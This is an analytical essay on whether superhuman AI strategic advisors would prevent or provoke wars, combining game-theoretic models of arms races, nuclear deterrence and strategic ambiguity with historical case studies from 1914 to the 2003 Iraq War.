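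Unless the costs of war are very high or very low, in every equilibrium states choose unpredictably among three levels of arms. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack, and states in between arm enough to deter hawks but too little to make attacking worthwhile. There is some chance of war in every period, even though each side sees the other's forces perfectly before deciding whether to fight.

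Each state lacks information about what its rival will choose next. Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with an earlier model by Powell, in which states take turns arming and can respond to each other's last move. That model produces lasting peace. An advisor that could predict a rival's next military budget might bring real states closer to that situation. But the two sides cannot both wait for the other to move first, and if a rival chooses unpredictably, even the best advisor can only give the odds of each choice.

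### Answering weapons that do not exist yet

A state with excellent forecasts may respond to a weapon before anyone has built it. American officials had to decide whether to do this with the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters, as Jervis recounts, thought it would be catastrophic if the Soviets got the bomb first.

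Early forecasts could slow an arms race or speed it up. If the advisors predict that both sides will spend heavily on a weapon and gain nothing, the governments can agree to ban it before either starts building it. But suppose a government's advisor puts the chance that its rival will build the weapon at 40 percent. In the stag hunt above, a 60 percent chance of restraint is too low, so the government starts its own programme. The rival's advisor predicts this and recommends building too, and the two sides end up with a weapon that might never have existed without the forecast.

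Faster responses have a similarly mixed effect. Jervis argues that when defence is cheaper than attack, each response in a race can be smaller than the one before. If a state needs to spend only 50 to offset 100 of its rival's spending, successive increases are 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the total approaches 200. If offsetting 100 costs 120 instead, the increases are 100, 120, 144 and so on, and the tenth response is about 619. The two sides reach that level in ten years if each response takes a year, but in ten months if advisors and automated factories cut the response time to a month. Faster responses do little harm when a race is settling down, but they leave governments much less time to stop one that is escalating.

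### Competing for better advisors

Governments might also race to acquire the advisors themselves. Each side would want better models, more computing power and better data about its rival, and would want to deny these to the other side. This is conjecture, but governments already compete over military AI more broadly.

In the commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) notes that the current American national security strategy says AI "will decide the future". China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead the field. When the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 performed better than Americans expected, American commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". These examples show what governments and commentators have said. Singer's conclusion that the race makes countries feel less secure is plausible, but he does not measure whether it does.

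Singer compares AI with earlier arms races, in which second place was still worth having. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, but the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against the American 3,700. Singer thinks leaders would not accept such ratios in AI, because they equate falling behind with losing everything. He leaves open whether a lead in AI would be permanent.

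In the stag hunt, restraint is a government's better choice only when the chance that its rival also holds back is above two-thirds. That threshold rises to seven-eighths if the government thinks being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0. Leaders who see AI as winner-takes-all therefore need to be much more confident that a rival will hold back before they will slow down, even if they have no wish to dominate it.

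Superhuman advisors would also be hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A system that can work out how to avoid a war can probably work out how to win one, so a government that buys it for safety may still frighten its rival. Singer adds that a rival's AI is hard to judge from outside, and recalls the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviets had more missiles. He also reports a widespread belief that AI favours whoever strikes first, and warns that it may be as mistaken as the belief before 1914 that attackers had the advantage.

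Rivals would also target the data an advisor relies on. Singer says recent Chinese war games have practised breaking an opponent's intelligence, to prepare for battles in which AI systems distort each other's picture of events. If rivals did this to strategic advisors in peacetime, each government would have reason to doubt reassuring assessments from its own advisor, and might arm as a precaution.

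Honest advice could still make this competition somewhat less urgent. If both governments learned that being second in AI was uncomfortable but survivable, worth 3 instead of −10 in the stag hunt, each would need only a slightly better than one-in-three chance that the other would hold back to justify holding back itself. But an advisor could not responsibly tell them this unless it was true, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

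## When does uncertainty keep the peace?

China can deter the United States with about a sixth as many warheads because no American president could be sure of destroying them all. That doubt helps keep the peace, and a superhuman advisor might remove it. Doubt can also restrain states when a crisis might get out of their control, or when a government won't say whom it would defend or what weapons it has. A vague agreement can help by letting both sides believe they got what they wanted. Bas and Schub found that uncertainty about coming shifts in power can also help keep the peace.

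### Destroying 200 weapons at once

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. If state A attacks state B's 200 nuclear weapons with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it should expect 10 to survive. At 99.9 percent, the expected number falls to 0.2, but if each shot succeeds or fails independently, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one weapon survives.

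| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected survivors out of 200 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

Small arsenals give much less protection. If B had only 20 weapons and A had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the risk that at least one would survive would be 18 percent.

The assumption of independence is the least realistic part of this calculation, because a single failure could spoil the whole attack. A's sensors might have mistaken a type of decoy for real launchers, or B might detect the strike and launch before the warheads landed. Suppose such a failure has a 5 percent chance of happening and would mean that A destroyed only half the weapons, leaving B with about 100. The risk of retaliation would then be at least 5 percent, however accurate A's strikes are when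 the plan works.

The average number of surviving weapons doesn't show this danger. If A destroys each weapon with 99.9 percent probability when the plan works, its overall chance of destroying any given weapon, including cases where the plan fails, is 97.4 percent. That leaves about five survivors on average, but A has a 78 percent chance of destroying everything and a 5 percent chance of facing about 100 weapons. If failures were independent at the same average rate, A would have only about half a percent chance of destroying everything and almost no chance of facing even 20 weapons. Correlated failures could therefore tempt a gambler to attack as well as frighten a cautious leader.

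A's doubt about its own estimate has a similar effect. If its advisor reports a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, the risk that any survive is 2 percent. If the leader thinks there is a one in ten chance that the advisor has misunderstood something basic and weapons would survive as a result, the risk is about 12 percent. A well-calibrated advisor would include such doubts in its own figure, but it would have little evidence for estimating them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a state cannot rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, and that testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a real strike. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could ruin the plan.

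Experts disagree about how much risk of retaliation is enough to deter. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), Daryl Press describes optimists who think a small chance of terrible retaliation would stop most rational leaders. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate leader in the middle of a war.

Both may be right about different situations. Suppose each surviving weapon would do A 20 units of harm, and an attack by B would do 100. At 99.9 percent, a first strike would bring A an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 units of harm. That is a lot to accept if B has no plan to attack, but if A's leader thinks there is more than a 4 percent chance that B is about to strike, A can expect less harm from attacking first than from waiting. The 5 percent chance of a fault that leaves B able to do the full 100 raises that threshold to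 8.8 percent. A's leader would then have to think an attack more than twice as likely before striking first, but a leader who felt sure that war was coming might still do so.

### Can AI find hidden forces?

States protect nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making hardening and hiding less effective. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons.) Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. At those rates, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017.

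Several shots at each silo would leave even fewer. Press explains that planners used to aim at most two ballistic missile warheads at a target because the first explosion might destroy the next incoming warhead. Better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. If three shots each have an independent 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent, so the third row of the table is plausible for weapons that cannot move.

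Hidden weapons are harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made hiding more difficult, and Press adds that AI can pick out faint patterns in the data. Lieber and Press also point out that the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Hidden forces can therefore become vulnerable, but a disarming strike might still have failed because the Soviet Union had other nuclear weapons.

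*Deterrence under uncertainty* (Geist, 2023) argues that AI will not remove the fog of war, and Lin (2025) reviews the argument in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Sensor data may be faulty or planted, so an analyst needs some theory of which data to ignore. Combining more data also takes more computing, and in the hardest cases the work grows faster than any computer could handle. If a search found 100 objects that could each be a launcher or a decoy, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations to consider.

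Lin points out that this limit applies to the worst cases. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer often takes much less computing. But an approximate answer good enough for an ordinary battle may not be for a disarming strike, where missing a few weapons could be catastrophic.

Geist's argument about countermeasures seems stronger to me than his argument about computing, and it closely fits the case of equal advisors. B knows its own forces better than A does, so B's advisor could simulate A's search for them, while A would have to plan without seeing the results of that simulation. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view of AI as a "fog of war machine". By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* attributes the danger to one side having much better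 AI than the other. Equal advisors would reduce that danger, but they could not make a small arsenal as safe as a large one.

The technical evidence is more reassuring for submarines than for silos. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Only AI that helps analyse the sounds submarines make offered a real improvement in detection, and that improvement was gradual. Mobile launchers probably fall between submarines and silos in vulnerability, because even after A finds one, the launcher may drive away before a missile arrives.

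A government that loses confidence in its nuclear forces may act dangerously even if no rival can find its weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to take risks with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons may automate its early warning, let local commanders launch, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States would. He says there is hardly any evidence yet to test this, and he considers AI built for specific tasks, not general advisors. Still, a general advisor that convinced a government its forces were vulnerable could lead it to take the same risks.

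### Leaving something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a more credible alternative, the threat that leaves something to chance. The state making this threat takes a step that might lead to war through accidents or reactions that neither government fully controls.

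Suppose states A and B would each lose 1,000 in a war, and the disputed issue is worth 10 to A and 30 to B. A would accept up to a 1 percent risk of war to avoid giving way, and B would accept up to 3 percent. If B puts its forces on alert and the shared risk rises to 2 percent, A should back down. Winter-Levy calls this kind of contest a "balance of nerves", which a weaker state can win if it cares more about the issue.

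If advisors could predict exactly which step would start a war, this kind of threat would stop working. Every earlier step would carry no risk of war, and taking the last one would be suicide. States might then push each other much harder, stopping just short of the step that both knew would start a war. But advisors are unlikely to predict that well, because war may depend on a broken radar or one officer's decision.

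Threatening a rival with the risk of war works only if the risk is real, so sometimes war happens. According to Baliga and Sjöström's survey, Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley in the 1750s to claim territory, not to start a war. Local commanders acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, and neither government could then back down. Small risks also add up when a state takes them repeatedly. Over ten crises with a 2 percent risk of war each, the chance of at least one war is about 18 percent.

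### Unclear promises

The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 makes it US policy to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist force against the island, but it does not promise to send troops. President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and his officials then said policy had not changed.

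Supporters of American ambiguity over Taiwan hope to restrain both Beijing and Taipei. Suppose Beijing would attack if it thought the chance of American intervention was below 40 percent, and Taipei would declare independence if it thought the chance was above 70 percent. If both governments put the chance at 55 percent, neither would act. But Taipei would declare independence if its advisors discovered that Washington had secretly decided to fight, and Beijing would attack if its advisors discovered that Washington had decided to stay out.

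If Washington has not decided whether to defend Taiwan, a 55 percent chance that it will may be the most accurate forecast available, and better advice would not remove the ambiguity. But no estimate can restrain both governments if Beijing is deterred only when the chance is at least 80 percent and Taipei would act even at 70. Critics of ambiguity have a similar worry. They think a clear promise would deter Beijing better, and that Washington could restrain Taipei by other means.

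### Unclear arsenals

Governments may also be vague about the weapons they have. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites Israel, whose silence about nuclear weapons may deter enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. It also cites Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons and a North Korean official who told American scientists that confirming the North's weapons might cause the United States to act.

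They model a big power, A, facing a small power, B, that may try to acquire advanced weapons. A may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist, which attacks when it thinks B is probably unarmed. B might want to reveal its weapons to deter an attack, but A could take this as a sign that B's leader might share them with terrorists. An armed B may therefore stay silent.

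Suppose A is a dove with probability 0.5, an opportunist with probability 0.4 and a hawk with probability 0.1. If A attacks, B loses 10 if it is unarmed and 4 if it is armed. A weapons programme lowers B's payoff by 0.6 and succeeds half the time. Compared with leaving B alone, an opportunist gains 2 by attacking an unarmed B and loses 8 by attacking an armed one.

If inspectors reveal whether B is armed, opportunists attack whenever it isn't. An unarmed B then faces a 50 percent chance of attack and an armed B only 10 percent, so B always runs the programme. The programme fails half the time, so the overall risk of attack is 30 percent.

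Without inspections, secret weapons help B only if A attacks, so B has less reason to seek them. In equilibrium, B runs the programme 40 percent of the time and ends up armed 20 percent of the time, which is just enough to make opportunists hesitate. Opportunists attack one time in four, and the overall risk of attack is 20 percent. Inspections therefore increase both the risk of attack and the chance that B gets the weapons.

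An advisor that could tell whether B was armed, despite B's secrecy, would have the same effect as inspections that B could not refuse. A might be better off not knowing, since its ignorance would reassure B, but it could hardly promise to ignore its own advisor. Baliga and Sjöström find that hawks and doves prefer ambiguity, because the information would not change what they do and they would rather B stayed unarmed. Only opportunists might want the information, and they would use it to attack.

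Ambiguity can also cause attacks that inspections would prevent. Suppose the programme in the example always succeeds and costs 1.2. With inspections, B always arms, opportunists never attack, and the risk of attack is 10 percent. With ambiguity, the risk is 20 percent, because opportunists sometimes gamble that B is unarmed.

In the earlier example based on Debs and Monteiro, A wanted to stop B from arming, and detection prevented war. Here an opportunist wants to attack B because it is weak, so detection can be dangerous. B may face both problems at once, and *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models such a state, with one enemy that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack it for becoming strong. Whether ambiguity about the state's strength is an equilibrium depends partly on how accurate its enemies' intelligence is.

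### Agreements that each side reads its own way

Some agreements succeed because they leave a difficult question open. The English text of United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 war, called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, while Arab governments took it to mean all of them. The wording helped the resolution pass but did not settle the dispute.

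Vagueness of this kind can offset mutual optimism about war. In the first 100-point example, overconfidence led A to want at least 70 and B at least 50, and no clear division could give both. Suppose a treaty gives A 45 and B 25 and covers the remaining 30 with a vague clause, and each side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning those points. A then values the treaty at 72 and B values it at 52, so both sign.

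If the advisors tell both sides that the clause is really an even bet, the treaty is worth only 60 to A and 40 to B, and both may reject it. But if the advisors also correct their governments' estimates of war, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and both should still sign. Correcting only the errors about the treaty would be worse than correcting neither. A superhuman advisor should correct both, but a leader might accept only one correction.

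### The harm that doubt does

Uncertainty also leads to false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. An advisor that could reliably recognise such errors would make both sides safer. Horowitz notes that faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, but warns that an officer who trusted an AI system too much might not question it as Petrov did.

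Doubt also makes states plan for the worst. Suppose B wants 10 weapons to survive an attack by A. If B knows A could destroy 80 percent, it needs 50 weapons. If it knows only that A could destroy between 80 and 95 percent, it may build 200 to be safe. A may then build more weapons in response. According to Press, the results of fearing a disarming strike include arms races, forces on high alert and deeper distrust.

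Uncertainty can also undermine deterrence, as it may have in 1914, when Edward Grey was late to warn Germany that Britain might fight. Baliga and Sjöström's survey suggests that doubt about strength is harder to manage than doubt about each side's costs of war. If both sides agree that state A has a 60 percent chance of winning, a mediator can propose a 60–40 split of what is in dispute, which each side prefers to war whatever its private costs. If the states have private information about the odds, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if they can make binding agreements.

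### When states can safely learn more

Peace is safer if A, the potential attacker, is unsure it could disarm B, but more fragile if B is unsure its own weapons would survive an attack. If B's forces really are secure, clearer knowledge helps both sides, because A learns that an attack would fail and B learns that it can wait before using its weapons. Both can learn this without A knowing where B's submarines are.

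If B's forces are vulnerable, B needs time to fix the problem before A can exploit it. If A's detection improves slowly, B can add decoys, change patrol routes or build quieter submarines. A sudden breakthrough may not leave B enough time, even if its advisor is as good as A's, because a shipyard would still take far longer to build a new submarine than the advisor took to recommend it.

A state that relies on a bluff needs other protection before its rival sees through it, such as an ally, defensive weapons or a rival that does not want to attack. If the rival's advisor is loyal, it will report the weakness as soon as it finds it, even if that protection is not yet in place.

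## Would better analysis have averted the wars blamed on miscalculation?

In the models, better analysis can prevent a war, cause one or change nothing, depending on the numbers used. We don't have such numbers for real crises, but historians know a good deal about what governments believed before some of them. Six conflicts that people often blame on miscalculation offer a rough test: the First World War, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, the Falklands War of 1982, the American wars with Iraq, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

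### Changing one thing in the past

To say that better advice would have prevented a war is to make a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have followed from something that never happened. Tetlock and Belkin proposed rules for judging such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, first published in 1996, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, amended them. One rule is to rewrite as little history as possible. Putting an AI system in the Kaiser's palace breaks it at once, since a world with such machines in 1914 would have had different armies and economies too. A smaller change is to imagine that on a certain date a leader receives a report he trusts, containing only what a superb analyst could have worked out from evidence within reach. (Whether real leaders trust such reports is a separate matter, and the 2026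 war with Iran bears on it.)

The assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. Levy's example of inconsistency is the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate of how the American economy would have grown without railways. Fogel assumed that cars would have helped to replace them, but the technology behind the car would also have made railways possible. In the same way, nobody can assume that Berlin would learn from its report what the British cabinet is thinking while London would not learn from its own what Berlin is doing.

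A prediction that better analysis would have averted a war should depend on few steps, because each step adds doubt. If there is an 80 percent chance that the analysis would have changed the leader's mind, an 80 percent chance that his ally would then have followed, and an 80 percent chance that the rival would then have responded peacefully, the chance of peace is only about half.

Even if better analysis had corrected the error blamed for a war, the two sides might have reached the same war by another route. The United States escalated in Vietnam after the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such incidents to streetcars, because anyone who missed one could catch the next. Whether better analysis would have averted a war therefore depends partly on what the two sides would still have been disputing without the error.

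### July 1914 and the British question

After the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, and Germany promised its support on 5 and 6 July. Levy examined the crisis in a 1990 article, which he reworked for a chapter in Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005). He distinguishes four possible outcomes, which he thinks Germany's leaders ranked in this order, from best to worst: a local war between Austria and Serbia; a continental war that drew in Russia, Germany and France; a settlement with large Serbian concessions; and a world war that drew in Britain as well. On his reading, they would therefore gamble on a continental war as long as they believed that Britain would stay out, at least until it was too late to save France.

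Their reaction when that belief collapsed is good evidence for this. On 29 July the German ambassador in London passed on Grey's warning that Britain could not stand aside if France became involved. Before dawn the next day, Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation and halt its army at Belgrade, and hinted that Germany might abandon its ally. On 1 August a mistaken report suggested that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone. The Kaiser promptly announced that the whole army would march east, over the objections of his chief of staff.

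Historians disagree about why Bethmann changed course. Marc Trachtenberg thinks he was reacting to news that Russia was about to mobilise part of its army. Levy answers that Bethmann had described this mobilisation as "far from meaning war", and that he hinted at abandoning Austria only after the message from London. Dale Copeland thinks Bethmann's pleas for restraint were insincere and meant to shift the blame. If Copeland is right, correcting the German error would have achieved little.

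Britain itself had not decided whether to enter the war. About three-quarters of the Liberal ministers in the cabinet opposed it, and Grey told the French ambassador on 29 July that the government had not made up its mind. French and Russian officials, who badly wanted a British commitment, were also unsure, so the German belief was more than wishful thinking. But the best evidence was in Berlin, in the army's plan to attack through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839. The invasion of Belgium finally swayed the reluctant ministers. An advisor could have worked out how undecided ministers would respond to that invasion, and told Bethmann in early July that his own army's plan was likely to bring Britain in.

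Grey had reasons to delay. He feared that a clear warning to Germany would embolden Russia, and his cabinet might have broken up over it. Levy thinks an informal warning before Austria's ultimatum of 23 July, or perhaps as late as 27 July, would have averted war, "at least for a time". If an advisor had told Grey that Berlin was urging Vienna on, his case for waiting would have been weaker. History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain’s Entry into World War I* suggests the opposite, that active British diplomacy as a neutral might have kept the peace. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that German leaders took risks because they expected Britain to be neutral.

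Vienna's advisor might have recommended a quick strike on Serbia. Several historians think such a strike could have stayed local if it had come while Europe was still outraged by the murder of Franz Ferdinand. But the Austrian army needed two weeks after mobilising before it could invade, and many of its soldiers were on harvest leave until 21 or 22 July. An advisor that found a way round these delays might have averted a general war by making it easier for Austria to start a local one.

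Correcting the error about Britain would have left German fear of Russia in place. Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 percent, and German leaders expected it to finish by 1917. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if the crisis had passed, Russia's growth would have forced Germany to give up its offensive plan and act more cautiously by 1917. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and found another pretext for war first. The National Interest's *The Great War* also rates the chances of a lasting peace as very slight. If Levy is right, a better long-range forecast would have strengthened the motive for preventive war.

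Scholars also disagree about whether German leaders misjudged the war itself. Jervis describes a mistaken faith in attack, which Van Evera calls a "cult of the offensive" and considers a principal cause of the war. Lieber argued in *The New History of World War I* (2007) that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". In his account, they wanted to dominate Europe, knew that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Herwig likewise argues in *Military Doomsday Machine* (2011) that decision-makers in all the main powers recognised the hazards.

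Van Evera's account implies that an advisor could have removed much of the case for attacking. In Lieber's view, the generals already knew the war would be long, so they would have learned nothing from a forecast of one. A forecast of defeat might still have been news to them, since leaders who fight to dominate a continent presumably think they have a fair chance of succeeding. Better analysis would probably have averted the war that summer, but it is much more doubtful that it would have averted a great war within the next few years. More than a century of research has not settled that question, and H-Diplo/ISSF concedes that scholars still cannot tell leaders what they should have done to avoid the war.

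### Japan had the forecast

Accurate forecasts of defeat did not stop Japan from attacking the United States in December 1941. That August, the Total War Research Institute, a government body founded the year before, was running a war game on paper. In *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*, the players act as the cabinet of a "Blue Country" and decide how to answer other powers' proposals. According to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog history, the institute concluded late that month that Japan would lose, and the War Ministry and army intelligence had reached similar estimates. The army had also assigned economists to study the main powers' war economies, in a unit that Makino (2015) describes in *On Report on Allied Economic Capacity for War*.

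The warnings may have failed partly because they never reached the right people. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* notes that the institute produced studies but had no role in advising the government. That cannot be the whole explanation if the War Ministry's own estimates were just as pessimistic. Wada reports in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that Japanese planners forecast a long total war before it began, and Moriyama questions the popular image of the Japanese as "information illiterate" in *Japan’s Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*.

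Japan's leaders did make one large error that an advisor could have challenged. Their plan for ending the war relied on Germany defeating Britain and on the United States then losing the will to continue. A good analyst could have told them that a surprise attack would make Americans more willing to fight, and that Germany was unlikely to invade Britain while fighting the Soviet Union.

That would have left Japan's leaders with the problem that made the gamble attractive. The United States, Britain and the Dutch colonies had cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and its stocks would last about two years. Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China, where Japan had been fighting since 1937, and the army refused to leave. The leaders saw a choice between certain decline and a small chance of escaping it. Kahneman and Tversky's finding about losses suggests that they would take the gamble.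 A more accurate forecast would have made the war look more hopeless, but it would also have made the decline look more certain. An advisor in Tokyo probably would not have prevented the war unless it also changed what the army was willing to give up.

An advisor in Washington might have had a better chance. Many American officials expected economic pressure to restrain Japan. Some historians think Roosevelt did not at first intend to stop all oil sales, and that his subordinates turned a partial restriction into a complete one. An advisor could have warned that a total embargo would set a deadline for war. Japan's prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, wanted to meet Roosevelt and, according to Friar Musings, hinted through back channels that he would drop Japan's hardest demands. The advisor could have assessed him too, but it might well have concluded that he could not make his own army obey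 an agreement.

### China enters the Korean War

By late September 1950 American-led forces had driven the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. Washington had to decide whether to stop there or go on and unify the country. On 3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials considered Panikkar too friendly to Beijing and thought the message was a bluff. On 12 October the CIA judged full-scale Chinese intervention possible but not probable that year.

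The evidence that China would intervene included an explicit threat and Chinese troop movements into Manchuria. But China's leaders had not yet made a final decision. On the day Zhou gave his warning, Stalin received a message from Mao Zedong saying that China would not send troops for the time being. The leadership argued about it for days. Mao issued the order on 8 October, then hesitated again when Soviet air support proved doubtful. Even a perfect analyst could only have estimated the probability of intervention on 3 October.

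An estimate of the odds of Chinese intervention might have been enough to justify stopping at the 38th parallel. Suppose Washington valued a unified Korea at 10, stopping at the parallel at 0, and a war with China at -50. Advancing would then make sense only if the chance of Chinese intervention was below about 17 percent. "Not probable" could mean any chance up to 50 percent. An advisor that replaced that phrase with an estimate of 30 or 40 percent would have made the case for stopping without claiming to know what Mao would do.

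Scholars disagree about what China wanted. The historian Chen Jian stresses that Mao had leaned towards intervention since August, for reasons that went beyond the safety of the border. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued from Mao's telegrams that once the Americans had crossed the parallel, Mao would not have been satisfied even if they had stopped short of the Chinese frontier. A halt at the parallel in early October would still have left the Chinese with little reason to cross the whole of North Korea and attack, since they were reluctant to fight even as an American army approached. By mid-November, large Chinese forces were hidden in the hills, and better analysis might have saved many American lives without preventing the fighting.

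Better analysis would not have settled the quarrel over who should rule Korea, but it could probably have averted the war with China. Truman wanted to avoid that war and could have done so by giving up the aim of unifying Korea by force, which he had adopted only after the fighting turned in his favour. The fighting ended in 1953 with a line close to the 38th parallel, where he could have stopped.

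### The Falklands

The Argentine junta that seized the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982 expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Its leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, later said he had thought a British military response highly unlikely. He also hoped the United States would stay neutral, because Argentina was helping it in Central America. Britain sent a fleet, the United States backed Britain, and more than 900 people died before Argentina surrendered in June.

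British policy had encouraged the mistake. In 1981 the government announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only regular naval presence in the area. Ministers had earlier explored handing over sovereignty and leasing the islands back, but dropped the idea after it angered Parliament. An analyst in Buenos Aires could have read those events as signs of weak commitment, as the junta did. The same analyst could also have inferred from Parliament's anger that a British prime minister who let a dictatorship keep a British territory by force would probably face a political backlash.

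London also failed to anticipate the invasion. The Franks Report, the official British inquiry published in January 1983, found that the government could not have foreseen the attack of 2 April, largely because the junta made its final decision only days before. It mildly criticised the intelligence system for giving too little weight to the Argentine press and to diplomatic signs of impatience. Critics thought the report let ministers off lightly. An advisor in London could have reported a rising probability of attack through March, and the government might then have deterred it by sending a submarine in time and issuing a public warning.

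Better analysis would probably have prevented this war, even if no one had become more peaceful. The junta wanted an easy success, partly to revive its popularity at home, and a war it was likely to lose would not have provided one.

The dispute over sovereignty would have continued and could have led to another attempt. Britain was planning to sell one of the two aircraft carriers it used in the war and to retire the other. A loyal advisor might have told the junta to wait until both were gone. If the junta had waited, Argentina could have taken the islands with much less chance of losing them, unless Britain had noticed the danger and kept its ships.

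### Two wars with Iraq

Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, had unusual access to officials on both sides. In *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011), he and Stephen Dyson argue that neither government would have chosen these wars if it had known all the relevant facts about the other.

The claim that better analysis would have averted the Gulf War is plausible but hard to prove. Iraq owed tens of billions of dollars after its war with Iran, some of it to Kuwait, and accused Kuwait of pushing down the price of oil. A week before Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States took no position on Arab border disputes. In July, an advisor in Baghdad could not have discovered an American decision to fight for Kuwait, because there was none, and President George H. W. Bush's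 advisors were still uncertain on the day of the invasion. But the advisor in Baghdad could have warned Saddam that taking all of Kuwait, which would put his army beside the Saudi oilfields, was far more likely to bring an American army than taking a strip along the border.

By January 1991 that uncertainty was gone. More than half a million American troops were in the region, and the United Nations had set a deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. Saddam stayed, apparently expecting that Americans would not tolerate heavy casualties. The ground war lasted about 100 hours. An advisor could have predicted that result far better than he did. But a humiliating retreat might have threatened his hold on power, and he may have cared more about keeping power than about saving his army.

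The main error in 2003 was American. Intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but Iraq had no stockpiles. United Nations inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002 without finding any, and on 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency said it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The US government had this evidence but read it as proof that Saddam was good at hiding things.

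Saddam made a matching error. According to Duelfer and Dyson, he assumed American intelligence was good enough to know that he had no such weapons, so he took the accusations for a pretext. He also stayed vague about whether he had them, to deter Iran. Equally capable advisors on both sides could have helped a great deal. Washington's would have considered that a ruler with nothing to hide might still act as if he had something, and Baghdad's would have told Saddam that the Americans believed their own accusations.

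How much conflict would have remained is less clear. David Lake tested the bargaining account on the Iraq War in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He found a commitment problem, since Saddam could not credibly promise never to rebuild his weapons, but he attributed the main failures of information more to biased decision-making in both capitals than to deliberate deception. He also stressed that the Bush administration badly underestimated the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. A better estimate would have widened the range of settlements that the United States preferred to war.

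Levy discusses a counterfactual by Frank Harvey, who argues that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too if he had won the presidency in 2000. One factor Harvey considers is the failure of American intelligence, which Gore would have inherited, so the counterfactual doesn't show that the war had deep causes no advisor could have removed. If two such different presidents would have fought on the same bad information, that is a reason to give more weight to the information and less to who was president. However, several of George W. Bush's advisors wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, and Duelfer's inquiry found that Saddam hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended. Asked in 2008 whether he would have gone to war with correct intelligence, Bush declined to speculate, but he would at least have found it much harder to persuade Congress and the British government.

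### Three different mistakes about Ukraine

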